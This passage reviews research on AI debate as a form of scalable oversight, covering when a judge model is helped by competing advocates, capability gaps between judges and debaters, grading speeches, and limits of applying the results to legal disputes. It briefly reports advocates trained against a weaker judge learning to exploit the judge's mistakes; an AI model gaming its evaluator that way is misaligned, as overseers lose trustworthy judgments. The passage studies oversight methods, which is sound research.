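These results seem to conflict. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, treats it as an open question whether truth has an advantage when both sides can argue well. The experiments differ in at least three conditions that could explain the disagreement.

Access to evidence is the best supported explanation. In the story experiment, the advocates had facts that the judge needed, and the quotation software stopped them from inventing others. The small models in Agarwal and Khanna's debates had no such source of evidence, so the judge could check the claims only against its own memory, which was the same as the advocates'.

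Hearing both sides also helps, but mostly in comparison with hearing only one. A lone persuader benefits from becoming more skilled, whether or not it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people. In one experiment, true claims were significantly more persuasive than false ones when humans argued for them, but not when language models did. The paper suggests that the advantage of truth may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found the opposite in debates, where both sides became more persuasive together.

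For debate to help, the advocates must be more capable than the judge, but not by too much. Advocates who know no more than the judge have little to add. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined code and logic problems whose answers a program could verify. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two pairings where the critic lacked that advantage, debate had no effect, and the judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critique to read. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

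If the debaters are much more capable than the judge, the judge may not be able to follow the dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreement step by step. The collaborative procedure did 6.3% better than debate on average for the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for the stronger ones.

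Training the advocates could change the balance again. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues in which advocates were trained against a weaker judge. The training raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the advocates to exploit the judge's mistakes. Choosing the best of several drafts, as in the story experiment, selects much less strongly for arguments that exploit such mistakes.

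### Grading the speech instead of the answer

A judge model can also grade how well someone argued, which doesn't have a known answer in the way a factual question does. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares models' ratings of more than 600 speeches on controversial topics with ratings by many people. The strongest models often ranked the speeches much as people did but gave systematically lower scores. Lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't change which of two speeches a judge rates higher, but it could make a speech miss a pass mark.

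Agreement with human raters shows only that a model can predict an audience's opinion of a speech, so this benchmark can't replace a test scored on right and wrong answers.

Arguments that persuade a judge more often can still be rated lower in quality. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, which had no correct answer. Advocate models persuaded the judge more often when they defended the view they already held. In direct comparisons, however, their arguments against that view were rated higher in quality, especially for clarity and relevance.

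### What carries over to hard cases

A court normally has the contract, the evidence and the law, whereas the story was hidden from the judge in the story experiment. A legal case is therefore closer to the tasks without a hidden text, where debate did little to improve the judge's own answer. The 28-point gain from debating the stories is a poor guide to how much opposing submissions would improve a legal verdict.

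The true side's advantage is also unlikely to carry over fully to legal disputes. An advocate for a wrong answer about a story has to quote from a text that supports the right one. In the builder's dispute, both lawyers can cite real evidence, since clause 8 helps the owner and the telephone call helps the builder.

Litigants don't usually have equally good advocates, either. Suppose that arguing for the right answer is worth 100 points on the Elo scale that Khan and colleagues used. Between equal advocates, the right side wins about 64% of the time. If the wrong side hires an advocate who is 150 points stronger, the right side wins 43% of the time. So even if judges may reach the right answer more often when both advocates improve, they can reach it less often when only the wrong side's advocate does. The debate results are therefore consistent with the large effect of exchanging advocates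 in real appeals.

Given the finding about advocates' own views, a party in a hard case might also get a less persuasive submission simply because its advocate model leans towards the other side.

Researchers can still measure helpful and harmful rates within a hard case, because some of its questions have settled answers. Experts may disagree about the effect of the telephone call, but the file shows whether the owner agreed to the extra work in writing. A researcher could ask the judge model about written consent before and after it reads a submission that falsely claims the owner gave it, then repeat the test with a submission that corrects an error. The one-advocate trials on legal questions recorded only whether the model changed its verdict, so they couldn't separate helpful changes from harmful ones. A model that abandons what the contract says because an advocate argued otherwise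 is unfit to decide the open question, though a model that passes the test may still decide it badly.
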